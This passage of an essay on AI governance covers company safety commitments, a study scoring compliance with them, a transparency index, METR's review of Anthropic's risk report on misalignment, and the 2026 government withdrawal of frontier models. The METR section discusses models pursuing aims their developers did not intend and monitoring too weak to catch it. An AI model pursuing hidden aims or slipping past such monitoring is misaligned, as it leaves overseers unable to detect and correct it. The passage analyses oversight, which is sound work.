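The point about liability separates this draft from SB 3444. Cimino also argues that a judge should decide whether to stop a model, because that power is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replies that this suits ordinary dangers such as an unsafe factory, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that the government's only source of information inside the company might be an evaluator the company chose.

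Anthropic's draft asked for rules that many of its competitors would resist, so calling it simply an attempt to escape regulation would be unfair. The draft is weakest on who enforces those rules. Anthropic may have wanted a judge between itself and the Commerce Department because the department had forced it to withdraw two models four months earlier.

### Promises to the White House

Much of what the public knows about safety at AI companies comes from promises rather than laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make a model work. Anyone who steals the weights can run the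 model without its safeguards. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House set no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company invites outsiders to attack its models in tests, and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence. Two researchers separately answered the questions for every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

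The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%.

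These scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do in private. A company with excellent security might reveal little about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some companies also scored low because a promise didn't fit them well. Several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

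The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises, so OpenAI's 83% does not mean that it kept 83% of them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. Most companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they did not produce any.

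Disclosure has since worsened by at least one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed many of the questions and added companies, so part of the drop comes from a harder test.

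### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident, has examined evidence that such scores cannot capture. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and claimed that as of July 2026 there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR assessed this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

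METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would notice if the risk rose. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company monitored its models less well than the published evidence suggested.

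Anthropic had one of the best scores for disclosure in the study by Wang and colleagues, but METR's review suggests that a company can publish a great deal and still leave readers with too favourable an impression. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR see confidential material and publish an unflattering verdict. However, METR has no legal right to such access, and a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse next time. METR can ask Anthropic for an explanation and judge it, but it cannot make Anthropic fix anything. Any consequences have to come from customers, investors or the state.

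### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The American government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could stop a frontier model within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. A company with millions of online users would struggle to exclude every foreigner without also shutting out other customers.

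Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks later, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

This is hard to reconcile with Veitch's strong thesis that states are losing the power to control AI. The company that ran the model obeyed an order from officials, who did not have to decide whether a model can break the law. Such orders have limits, since no government can recall a model that people all over the world have already downloaded. But the most capable American models run on their developers' own servers, so a single order to the developer can still be effective.

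Whether Anthropic was accountable to the law is less clear. The order had a legal basis, since the Commerce Department was using powers granted by Congress. But Congress wrote those powers to control exports, and no statute defined in advance what would make a model too dangerous to sell. Export control law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. Anthropic could have brought a constitutional challenge, but probably not a claim that officials had weighed the evidence badly. This fits Hayek's warning about officials who have legal authority but are not under legal control.

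The rules that followed are also hard to examine. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can see the most powerful models up to 30 days before their release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The article argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market has a strong reason to cooperate.

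Secrecy can be justified if the details would show an enemy which abilities worry the government most, but it also makes favouritism hard to detect. If officials delayed one company's model for three weeks and approved a similar one from a company whose executives had given money to the president's allies, outsiders would need published standards or reasons to tell whether safety or politics explained the difference. There is no evidence that such favouritism has occurred.

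If the models were dangerous, the public got some protection, and the government acted much faster than a court would have. But an administration that can order a withdrawal without explaining it can also decide not to order one, and people harmed by a model it approved would have no standard to hold the administration to. Mowshowitz would prefer a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court. A statute creating one could keep the speed of the June order and still make officials give their reasons to a judge.
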